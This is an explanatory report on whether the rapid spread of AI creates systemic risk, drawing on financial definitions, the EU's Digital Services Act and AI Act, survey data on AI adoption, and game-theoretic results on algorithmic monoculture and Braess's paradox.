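# Does the rapid spread of AI create systemic risk?

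## What makes a risk systemic?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a network, stops working properly, not just some of its members. Economists developed the idea to explain bank runs and financial crises. Lawmakers and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because the people and firms adopting AI tools already share platforms, suppliers and sources of information. For example, a thousand firms might each use an AI tool to approve payments. If each firm had an unrelated error at some point in the year, one might pay an invoice twice and another might block a loyal customer. But if all thousand had the same error in the same hour, none of them could pay anyone.

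Independent and shared errors can cause the same average damage but differ in how often many firms fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day. An average of ten firms then fail per day, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is about 3, and a day with fifty failures almost never happens. If one shared fault causes all the errors, no firm fails on ninety-nine days out of a hundred, and every firm fails on the remaining day. More generally, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of firms, p the chance of an error and ρ the correlation between any two firms' errors. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. A manager can't detect this correlation from the firm's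 own record, because the firm's error rate is 1% in every case.

Ten failures are a nuisance, since customers can go to the other 990 firms. When all thousand fail, there is nobody to switch to.

### The meaning in finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board for guidance on which parts of finance were systemically important. The resulting *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance.

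A collapse in the price of an asset, even one that makes millions of people poorer, is not a systemic event unless it disrupts a financial service such as lending. A breakdown in finance is not systemic either if it has no significant spillover to the rest of the economy.

IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed assessing systemic importance by size, substitutability (whether others could provide the same service after a failure) and interconnectedness. They added that small institutions can be significant as a group if they fall into distress at the same time. They also said that systemic importance is a matter of degree and changes with circumstances. In a weak economy, they noted, the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence.

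Scholars disagree about whether systemic risk requires harm to spread from one part of a system to another. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott's much-cited definition, under which an entire system breaks down and the evidence is "co-movements (correlations) among most or all parts". Other definitions, collected from several fields in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), require one failure or loss to lead to another. Steven Schwarcz describes a series of losses passing along institutions or markets, and Dirk Helbing describes "cascading" failures in a network, as opposed to statistically independent ones. If a thousand firms fail because they rent the same faulty AI model, no firm has caused another to fail, so a strict cascade definition would exclude the case. Kaufman and Scott's definition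 includes it, as does the guidance on groups of small institutions. The wider definition seems better here, since customers lose service either way.

### Two EU laws

The European Union uses the term "systemic risk" in two laws on digital technology, but its meaning in both differs slightly from its meaning in banking.

The older law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population, to assess at least once a year any systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. The law lists four categories of systemic risk but does not define the term. The categories are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and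 public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The law covers AI through the features that platforms build into their services, and also directly since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

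The yearly overview by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work together, shows how much these headings cover. Platforms and civil society groups reported risks from counterfeit goods, live animals and illegal offers of accommodation, and members of the Board added forged passports. The AI-related items include sexual deepfakes and realistic fake reviews, which sellers can produce at scale with generative AI.

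The Digital Services Act (DSA) treats both unsafe toys and fake reviews on online marketplaces as systemic risks, but fake reviews would interest a financial regulator more. An unsafe toy injures the child who plays with it. Ten thousand listings may mean ten thousand injuries, which is terrible, but the marketplace still matches buyers with sellers. When shoppers cannot tell fake reviews from real ones, however, the honest reviews lose their value too, and the review system stops working.

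Critics have mostly objected to this looseness. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes the values that the law protects as "vaguely-defined and contestable". Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared the assessments that social media companies had published and found that very few define systemic risk, and those that do stay close to the wording of the law. The companies also rate the severity of a risk differently. Snapchat uses three levels, Pinterest four, Meta and TikTok five, and Google uses no scale. Hacker and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, also ask whether the system the law refers to is the whole platform, its recommendation algorithm, its advertising system or the wider digital world around it.

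The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does define systemic risk, and the main complaint is that the definition is too narrow. Under *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the Act's definitions, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

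Hacker and colleagues consider it a conceptual mistake to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. Research on finance attributes systemic risk to interactions between the parts of a system, whereas this definition attributes it to the capabilities of a single part. The definition may therefore exclude a modest model embedded in critical infrastructure and include a powerful one that hardly anyone relies on. An older model can also drop out of the "most advanced" group when developers release stronger ones, even though its users and faults have not changed. The condition about the EU market is another problem, because discrimination and damage to democratic debate are hard to express in market terms.

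Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have legitimate reasons for the rule, such as setting a clear threshold or sparing small companies the paperwork. But they object to presenting a decision about whom to regulate as a definition of the risk. They prefer the DSA's open list to the AI Act's formal definition because the list does not depend on which models are the most advanced.

Carey argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act mainly stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do, and that the companies that build these models decide much of what it covers. He overstates part of the contrast with finance by treating financial systemic risk as failures from within the system, when the IMF, BIS and FSB definition expressly includes shocks from outside. But he is right that the Act, unlike the financial definition, does not refer to one identifiable system with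 a known function.

### How separate decisions add up

Systemic risk builds up from choices that each look sensible to the person making them. This happens because of externalities, which are harms or benefits of a decision that fall on people who did not make it. A firm that picks the same AI supplier as its rivals gets a cheap and proven product, but it also increases the number of firms that will fail together, and part of the harm falls on the other firms' customers. The IMF, BIS and FSB staff put externalities at the centre of their definition of systemic risk because a bank has a strong incentive to manage its own risk and return but little incentive to manage how its risks affect everyone else. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when one customer's bug report leads to a repair for all the others.

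These side effects spread through a digital ecosystem, a network of platforms, software, suppliers and users that depend on one another's technology and data. A small online shop might rent its website from one company, take payments through another and answer customers with a chatbot from a third. If the chatbot and payment companies both run on the same cloud provider, a failure there can take down both services, even though none of the shop's contracts mention that provider.

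Diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population, determines how quickly such dependence builds up. The share of people who have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first because there are few users to learn from, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when few people remain to adopt. The simplest model of this is the logistic equation, dp/dt = rp(1 − p), in which p is the share of eventual users who have already adopted and r sets the speed. With r equal to 1 per year, a technology at 10% reaches about 23% after one year, 45% after two and 69% after three. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 years, and doubling r cuts it to 2.2. A regulator who reviews the market every two years could therefore see a product go from niche use to nearly half the market between reviews.

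The adoption curve shows only the number of adopters. It looks the same whether a thousand firms buy a thousand different tools or all buy the same one, and whether they use it to write birthday greetings or run payroll. Fast diffusion alone is therefore not evidence of systemic risk. For the risk to be systemic, something must connect the many separate decisions to a common harm, and there are four main ways this can happen.

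Competition can leave everyone worse off even when the technology works perfectly. If job applicants use AI to send out ten times as many applications, employers receive more than they can review and no applicant's chances improve, yet anyone who stops has a worse chance than the rest.

Firms can make the same errors even when rivalry isn't the cause. If several lenders use the same model, or different models with the same blind spot, they will turn down the same creditworthy person, who then has nowhere else to borrow.

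Failure can also spread from one part to the next. When a service breaks down, its users may switch to an alternative, which then fails under the extra load. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and often other systems) can also pass a wrong instruction to other agents that act on it.

Finally, many small uses can together damage a resource that everybody shares. Fake reviews, for example, erode the trust that makes reviews useful, and a person who posts one bears almost none of that harm.

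In practice, the routes overlap. An outage at a common supplier starts as a shared failure, but may become a spreading one within minutes as backup services fail. Hacker and colleagues classify the risks differently, by where the AI sits: in a single model that many depend on, in several models that fail together, in a platform, or in an institution such as a court or a bank. Their classification is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but knowing how the harm comes about is more useful for judging evidence, because each route requires a different kind of proof.

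### A working test

The definitions have enough in common to yield a test with three parts. A risk from the spread of AI is systemic if:

1. the harm comes from interaction between users or systems, or from a common cause, and not from unrelated faults;
2. it impairs the function of the system, such as moving money, matching workers with jobs or letting buyers judge a product;
3. it reaches people who did not choose the technology.

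The first condition draws on Kaufman and Scott's co-movements and Helbing's cascades. The requirement that a function be impaired comes directly from the financial guidance, and it also usefully requires anyone who alleges a systemic risk to name the system. The last condition is a more general form of spillover to the real economy. The test sets no threshold for how advanced the AI must be. It also leaves out irreversibility, one of Hacker and colleagues' criteria, because irreversibility affects how bad a systemic failure would be more than whether the failure is systemic.

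A thousand payment firms with unrelated errors do not meet the first condition, however large their combined losses. A thousand firms with the same error in the same hour do meet it, but the risk is systemic only if the payment system also stops working. The system keeps working if they are a thousand out of a million and their customers can easily pay through someone else. But if they handle most of a country's payments, it fails, and shopkeepers who have never used an AI tool lose a day's trade.

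Cases are harder to classify when one model harms a great many people in the same way. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to child murder. They regard a case like that as a serious individual harm, but not a systemic one if it stays exceptional. A hundred thousand such falsehoods would have a common cause and could harm people who never used the chatbot. They would still not be systemic unless they also impaired a function, for instance if courts or employers could no longer rely on written records about people. The test used here is stricter on discrimination than Hacker and colleagues' framework, which already treats bias as systemic when it affects large parts of a protected group across the EU. This test also requires evidence that the labour or credit market no longer works for the people it excludes, perhaps because every employer screens with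 the same model.

Many separate harms of the same kind do not by themselves make a risk systemic, though a hundred thousand separate injuries can easily be worse than a market that stops for an afternoon. The two kinds of risk need different remedies. When errors are unrelated, a firm that fixes its own reduces the total. But when firms share a supplier, even one that checks its own tools carefully can still fail along with the rest if that supplier fails.

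## How fast is AI spreading, and how deeply is it used?

AI is spreading quickly, but most people and firms that use it still use it lightly. The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all in a stated period. Intensity of use is how much they use it and how important the tasks are. A bank that lets a model approve loans would have to stop lending if the model failed, but a bank whose staff only use a chatbot to polish emails could keep lending without it.

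Published adoption rates range from under a fifth to more than two-thirds. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Stanford HAI's yearly review of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 53%. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data tabulated by a consultancy in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Using the same survey, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated a rate of 40.7% for businesses with 250 or more employees in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses buy AI, based on payment records from Ramp, a corporate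 spending platform. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, puts adoption at 69% of firms.

| Source | Population | Period | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, via IT之家 | People aged 15–64, worldwide | April–June 2026 | Any visit to a generative AI tool, estimated from device data | 18.8% |
| Stanford HAI | US adults aged 18–64 | 2025 | A "yes" to using generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 53% |
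| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | AI in any business function | 25.0% |
| Census Bureau, averaged by Willison | US businesses with 250 or more employees | Six surveys to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 40.7% |
| Ramp, via Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
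| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025–January 2026 | An executive's report that the firm uses AI | 69% |

### Why the figures for people differ

The AI Index's 53% figure covers Americans aged 18 to 64, according to a footnote to the chart. The report's highlights don't name a country, so readers could mistake it for a share of the world's population. The figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 people. Respondents with a job answer separate questions about using generative AI at work and elsewhere, and they count as users if they say yes to either. The newest figure in the series, from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, is 61.8% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024.

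Geography doesn't explain the whole difference, because Microsoft's figure for the United States in the same quarter was 33.0%, little more than half the survey's 61.8% for nearly the same age group. Microsoft's method may be part of the reason. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) describes an estimate based on anonymised usage data and adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft measures visits to 19 AI tools mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, then scales the result up to cover phones. People who use ChatGPT only on a phone are therefore counted only through that scaling.

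The survey counts phone users directly, but its questions have no time limit, so a person who opens a chatbot twice a year can also say yes. Recruiting people online might also inflate the result. This seems less worrying because *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey's figure for ChatGPT use closely matches one from researchers who sampled by address and included people without internet access. The survey is probably the better guide to how many Americans use AI at all. Microsoft's estimate is more useful for comparing countries because it uses the same method for all of them, although its data are thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. It shows worldwide use rising from 16.3% at the end of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 18.8% in the second.

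AI adoption in the United States has grown more slowly than in the previous section's S-curve example, where r was 1 per year. If every American aged 18 to 64 eventually takes up AI, the rise from 44.6% to 61.8% in seven quarters implies an r of about 0.4. If only three-quarters ever do, r is about 0.7. Adoption rose fastest between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and August 2024, when the survey first asked about AI and nearly half of working-age Americans already used it.

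### Why the figures for firms differ

The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks and has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. Roughly a third of the apparent rise from 3.7% to 25.0% is due to the new wording.

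A furniture factory that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The pattern across industries is consistent with this. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), reports that when the question changed, reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services such as law and consulting.

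The second change seems to have mattered less. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The overall figure was 24.6% in the last survey before the switch, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it.

Firms with at least 250 employees adopt AI more often than smaller ones. They make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56.2% of the jobs, by Allen's figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census Bureau researchers, puts AI adoption in the winter of 2025–26 at 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The second figure is more relevant to systemic risk, since the failure of one large bank affects far more people than the failure of one small accountant.

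Yotzov and colleagues' 69% needs the same care. Allen describes the American part of their survey as weighted by employment, so its 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. He thinks this figure is so far above the Census Bureau's 18% mainly because the surveys' samples and units differ. He seems to overstate the effect of these differences, because weighting by employment only raises the Census figure to 32% for about the same months, leaving 46 points unexplained. Allen's other suggestions may account for more of the gap than he allows. Businesses answering the Census Bureau may still take the question to mean substantial use, about a tenth of them don't know the answer, and senior executives may feel pressure to report that they are using AI to become more efficient.

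Payment data avoid the problem of how survey questions are worded but have other limitations. Ramp's figure covers only businesses in its own transaction data, which are not a representative sample of all firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the figure misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The figure also counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

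### Hours, tasks and effects

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The team also surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who averaged 1.8 hours, according to NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. These shares include firms that don't use AI, so they are higher than they would be among users alone. But even if every firm that reported a productivity effect uses AI, about five in six firms that use AI reported none. When the Census Bureau asked businesses about the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change in employment from AI, and the rest split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer.

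Generative AI use at work grew between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which is based on the Real-Time Population Survey. The share of employed adults who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Workers used it for 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1%, which is equivalent to about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. They estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%.

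About three-quarters of that growth in AI-assisted hours came from more people using the tools, and a quarter came from heavier use by each user. This split is based on dividing the hours by the number of users, which suggests that a worker who used AI in a given week used it for about 15% of working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026. The calculation assumes that users and non-users work similar hours.

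Bick and colleagues describe American AI adoption in 2026 as "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. Yet no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and for most tasks where AI was used, fewer than half of the workers used it. Two people with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI.

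Firms show the same pattern. The Census researchers found that 57% of businesses using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two-thirds used it only to assist with tasks, not to take them over.

### Agents

Hours of use are a poor measure of how much AI agents do, because an agent can carry out hundreds of actions unattended. The best broad survey of firms' use of agents is one from 2025 by the consultancy McKinsey. Stanford HAI reports that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of the survey's respondents were using agents at scale. Even in information technology and knowledge management, the functions with the most activity, about two-thirds or more reported no use. Among technology companies, 24% were using agents at scale in software engineering.

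Signs of growth since then come mostly from programming. In the first quarter of 2026, developers around the world uploaded code changes 78% more often than a year earlier, which Microsoft links to AI coding tools. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that customers' spending of credits on agent features at GitHub, the company's code-hosting business, had more than doubled (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026). The number of daily users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows*, 2026).

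These growth rates are given without a starting level. They don't show what share of firms run agents, or whether the agents do essential work. Use outside programming may be growing just as fast, but there is little public data on it.

### Comparison with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared AI with two earlier technologies by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product. The chart in the AI Index counts from 1981 for the personal computer (PC), when the IBM PC went on sale; from 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic; and from 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT was released. More than half of working-age Americans were using generative AI within about three years, a much faster spread than that of the PC or the internet. Computer use was 69% in 2003, 22 years after the IBM PC's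 release and the last year of that series. At work, however, Bick and colleagues found that AI had spread about as fast as the PC.

AI has spread faster than the PC and the internet did, in large part because people already owned the equipment they needed. A PC was an expensive purchase in 1981, and a household that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a phone line. ChatGPT users needed only a web browser. Stanford HAI notes that most generative AI tools are still free or nearly free, and trying one takes a few minutes.

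Software companies can also add AI to products people already use. Each new machine has to be built and delivered, but a company can send a software update to millions of customers overnight. Some of those customers become AI users without deciding to. The supplier can later change the model behind the feature for all of them on the same day, which no PC maker could do with machines it had already sold.

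Fast adoption is weaker evidence of dependence for AI than it was for the PC. A family that spent a month's income on a computer in the 1980s had a strong reason to use it, whereas a person who tries a free chatbot has spent nothing and may never use it again. But use can deepen even when the price is low, especially once a firm has built its procedures around the tool.

### Does consequential use spread slowly?

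The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection to the PC comparison in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They note that it leaves out hours of use and the high cost of buying a PC, and that by another measure AI might even be spreading more slowly.

More broadly, they distinguish progress in AI from its effects on the economy. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals try the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. The early steps can take months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last to take decades, because it depends on how quickly people learn new skills, managers redesign jobs and regulators settle who is liable for mistakes. They expect particular caution where errors are dangerous, as in medicine, because a model that does well in tests may do badly in a hospital.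 This delay between invention and consequential use is also part of their case for relying on society's resilience.

If they are right, what AI can do should be a poor guide to where people use it, and it mostly is. Bick and colleagues found that "exposure scores", which predict which jobs AI could affect most, explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. Adoption is also lowest in personal services and in tasks that are manual or involve direct contact with people, some of which carry responsibility for care or safety. The small effects that executives reported in the winter of 2025–26 are also consistent with AI's capabilities being a poor guide to its use.

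High-risk industries are not avoiding AI, though they may be keeping it away from dangerous tasks. Finance and insurance, where a shared failure could do great harm, is among the faster adopters. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of businesses in the sector used AI in spring 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. Health care and social assistance was also slightly above the national rate in early October, at 27.6% compared with 24.6%. The Bureau asks about AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses it to write up appointment notes counts the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

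Programming is the clearest exception. Within a couple of years, developers have moved from asking AI for suggestions to letting agents do the work. Programming may be a special case, because programmers can often test an answer at once and undo a mistake, which a surgeon cannot. Bick and colleagues also found that people who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, perhaps because most of the effort lies in first learning the tool. If so, use could deepen much faster than the history of factories and electricity suggests.

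Narayanan and Kapoor's claim holds for the average job through mid-2026, but it is harder to judge for the uses that matter most for systemic risk. Surveys of working hours would miss a model that screens every loan application overnight, because it takes up none of an employee's time. A credit market could come to depend on a few such models while the average executive still used AI for an hour and a half a week.

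## How can choices that make sense one by one leave everyone worse off?

A new road can make every journey slower, even when every driver picks the fastest route. This is Braess's paradox, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. In the standard textbook example, from Easley and Kleinberg's *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012), 4,000 drivers travel between the same two places. They can go through town A, on a narrow road followed by a motorway, or through town B, on a motorway followed by a narrow road. Each motorway takes 45 minutes however busy it is. Each narrow road takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, because some would switch if either route were faster. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

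Then a free link opens between A and B that takes almost no time to cross. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and neither motorway, and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every journey takes 80. A driver who went back to an old route would spend 40 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a motorway, or 85 in all, so nobody goes back. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

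No driver has made a mistake. An extra car on a full narrow road delays each of the others by only a hundredth of a minute, but with 4,000 cars that adds up to 40 minutes of other people's time. If the drivers could all agree to avoid the link, each would save 15 minutes. Something similar may happen on real roads. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city tore down an expressway.

### Two firms and one algorithm

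An accurate algorithm can have the same effect as the new road. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a state called monoculture. People usually worry about monoculture because of rare shocks, as when one disease wipes out a region's only crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether sharing an algorithm could also do harm without a shock, when the algorithm works as intended.

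In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Any given candidate would be equally valuable to either firm, but neither firm can observe that value directly. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or an outside vendor's algorithm, and both kinds of ranking contain errors. The human evaluators' errors are independent of the other firm's. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked available candidate on its own list.

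Suppose there are three candidates. The best is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. In the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is multiplied by a factor q for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. For humans, q is 0.5, so a ranking with one pair reversed is half as likely as the correct one, and a ranking with all three pairs reversed is an eighth as likely. For the algorithm, q is 0.45. Human evaluators therefore put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time.

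The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Rival uses humans | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses humans | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.465 | 0.439 |

If the rival uses humans, a firm that adopts the algorithm raises its chance from 0.442 to 0.465. If the rival already uses the algorithm, adopting it raises the chance from 0.430 to 0.439. Each firm therefore adopts it whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.439, slightly less than the 0.442 they had when both used humans.

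The loss arises because firms that use the same algorithm can't correct each other's errors. Both miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 12.3% of the time. A human evaluator makes this mistake more often, 14.3% of the time. But when the first firm's evaluators overlook someone, the second firm's may not, so both firms miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time. Over a thousand rounds of hiring, the firms miss the best candidate about seven more times if they share the algorithm.

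The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use humans. The chance that one of them hires the best candidate is then 0.895, compared with 0.884 when both use humans and 0.877 when both use the same algorithm. This arrangement doesn't last, because the firm using humans can improve its own chance by switching to the algorithm.

The trap also requires an algorithm that is only slightly better than humans. If human accuracy is held fixed, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only when it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its humans. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost independence, and both firms do better than before.

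A firm in this trap would have trouble noticing it. If the firm tested the algorithm against its own evaluators while its rival kept using the algorithm, it would correctly find that the algorithm led to better hires (0.439 against 0.430). The test would give the firm no reason to stop using the algorithm.

### Why the result is general

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the trap exists whenever rankings meet two conditions. Let π and σ be two independently drawn rankings, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates π ranks first and second.

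The first condition is a preference for the first position. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either one must still be better, on average, than the second choice:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

The firm hiring second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with a copy of its rival's. If both rankings have the same first choice, the firm gets a second choice either way. If their first choices differ, the fresh ranking gives the firm its first choice, while the copy gives it only a second choice. In the example, a firm hiring second gets the best candidate 31.3% of the time with a fresh human ranking, but 28.6% of the time with a copy of its rival's equally accurate ranking.

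The second condition is a preference for weaker competition. The firm hiring second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Let σ now come from a more accurate source than π, and let τ be another ranking as accurate as π. If π₁(−x) is the value of π's first choice once candidate x has gone, the condition is

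E[π₁(−σ₁)] < E[π₁(−τ₁)],

where σ₁ and τ₁ in the brackets stand for the candidates themselves. In the example, a firm that uses humans and hires second gets the best candidate 28.9% of the time after a rival with the algorithm and 31.3% of the time after a rival with humans.

The theorem is that if both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though both would do better if neither adopted it.

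For the proof, let F(A) and F(H) be the first firm's expected payoffs from hiring with the algorithm and with humans. Let S(X, Y) be the second firm's expected payoff when its rival used X and it uses Y. A firm is equally likely to hire first or second, so if its rival uses X, it compares F(A) + S(X, A) with F(H) + S(X, H).

Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans, and a rival that uses it. The firm then prefers humans, because it does equally well when it hires first and, by the first condition, better when it hires second. Now make the algorithm steadily more accurate. A perfect algorithm would be worth adopting, so there must be some accuracy in between at which the firm is indifferent:

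F(A) + S(A, A) = F(H) + S(A, H).

The left side is also the total for the two firms when both use the algorithm. When both use humans, the total is F(H) + S(H, H). By the second condition, S(H, H) is larger than S(A, H), since the algorithm is now the stronger competitor. Both firms would therefore do better if they both used humans. A tiny improvement in the algorithm makes each firm strictly prefer it, even though both would still do better with humans. If the rival uses humans, the algorithm is always the better choice because it is more accurate and just as independent of the rival.

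The proof doesn't require malfunction or bias, but it does depend on the kind of errors in the rankings. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if evaluators see each candidate's true value plus a random Gaussian (bell-shaped) or Laplace error. But with fifteen candidates and Laplace errors, the first condition can fail, and a firm may do better by copying its rival. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, evaluators in effect fill each place on the list with a fresh draw from the remaining candidates. The second choice on a shared ranking is then as good as the pick from a new, independent ranking of those candidates, so sharing a ranking makes no difference. Applying the theorem to real recruiters would first require finding out which kind of error they make.

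### How large can the loss be?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are mostly small. In one, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. In another, with Gaussian errors, the loss is about 4%. They left open how large the losses could be.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answered that question in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 theorem.) They used the price of anarchy, which is the best total outcome divided by the worst total outcome that can result when everyone chooses for themselves. A value of 1 means that free choice does not reduce the total. In the three-candidate example, the price of anarchy is 0.895 divided by 0.877, or 1.02.

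For traffic the fraction is inverted, because shorter travel times are better. A planner would keep the link on Braess's roads open but send only 500 drivers over it, for an average journey of 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80 divided by 64.7, or 1.24. It cannot exceed 4/3 on a road network where delays rise in a straight line with traffic.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that firms making hiring decisions separately always get at least half of what the best plan would give them (a price of anarchy of at most 2). This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, including rankings from several competing vendors.

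The proof compares the best plan with an equilibrium in which the firms hire in the same order. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, the candidate it would hire under the best plan is either still available or already hired by an earlier firm. Kleinberg and colleagues call the candidates already hired "snatched". One of these two groups must account for at least half the best plan's value.

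Suppose the snatched candidates account for at least half of the best plan's value. By definition, other firms have hired all of them in the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best plan.

Now suppose the available candidates account for more than half the value of the best plan. One firm could switch to the ranking it would use under that plan while the others stay as they are. If its planned candidate is available, the firm hires either that person or someone higher on the same ranking, who should on average be at least as good. What the firms would each get by switching alone therefore adds up to more than half the value of the best plan. In an equilibrium no firm can gain by switching, so together the firms must already be getting at least that much.

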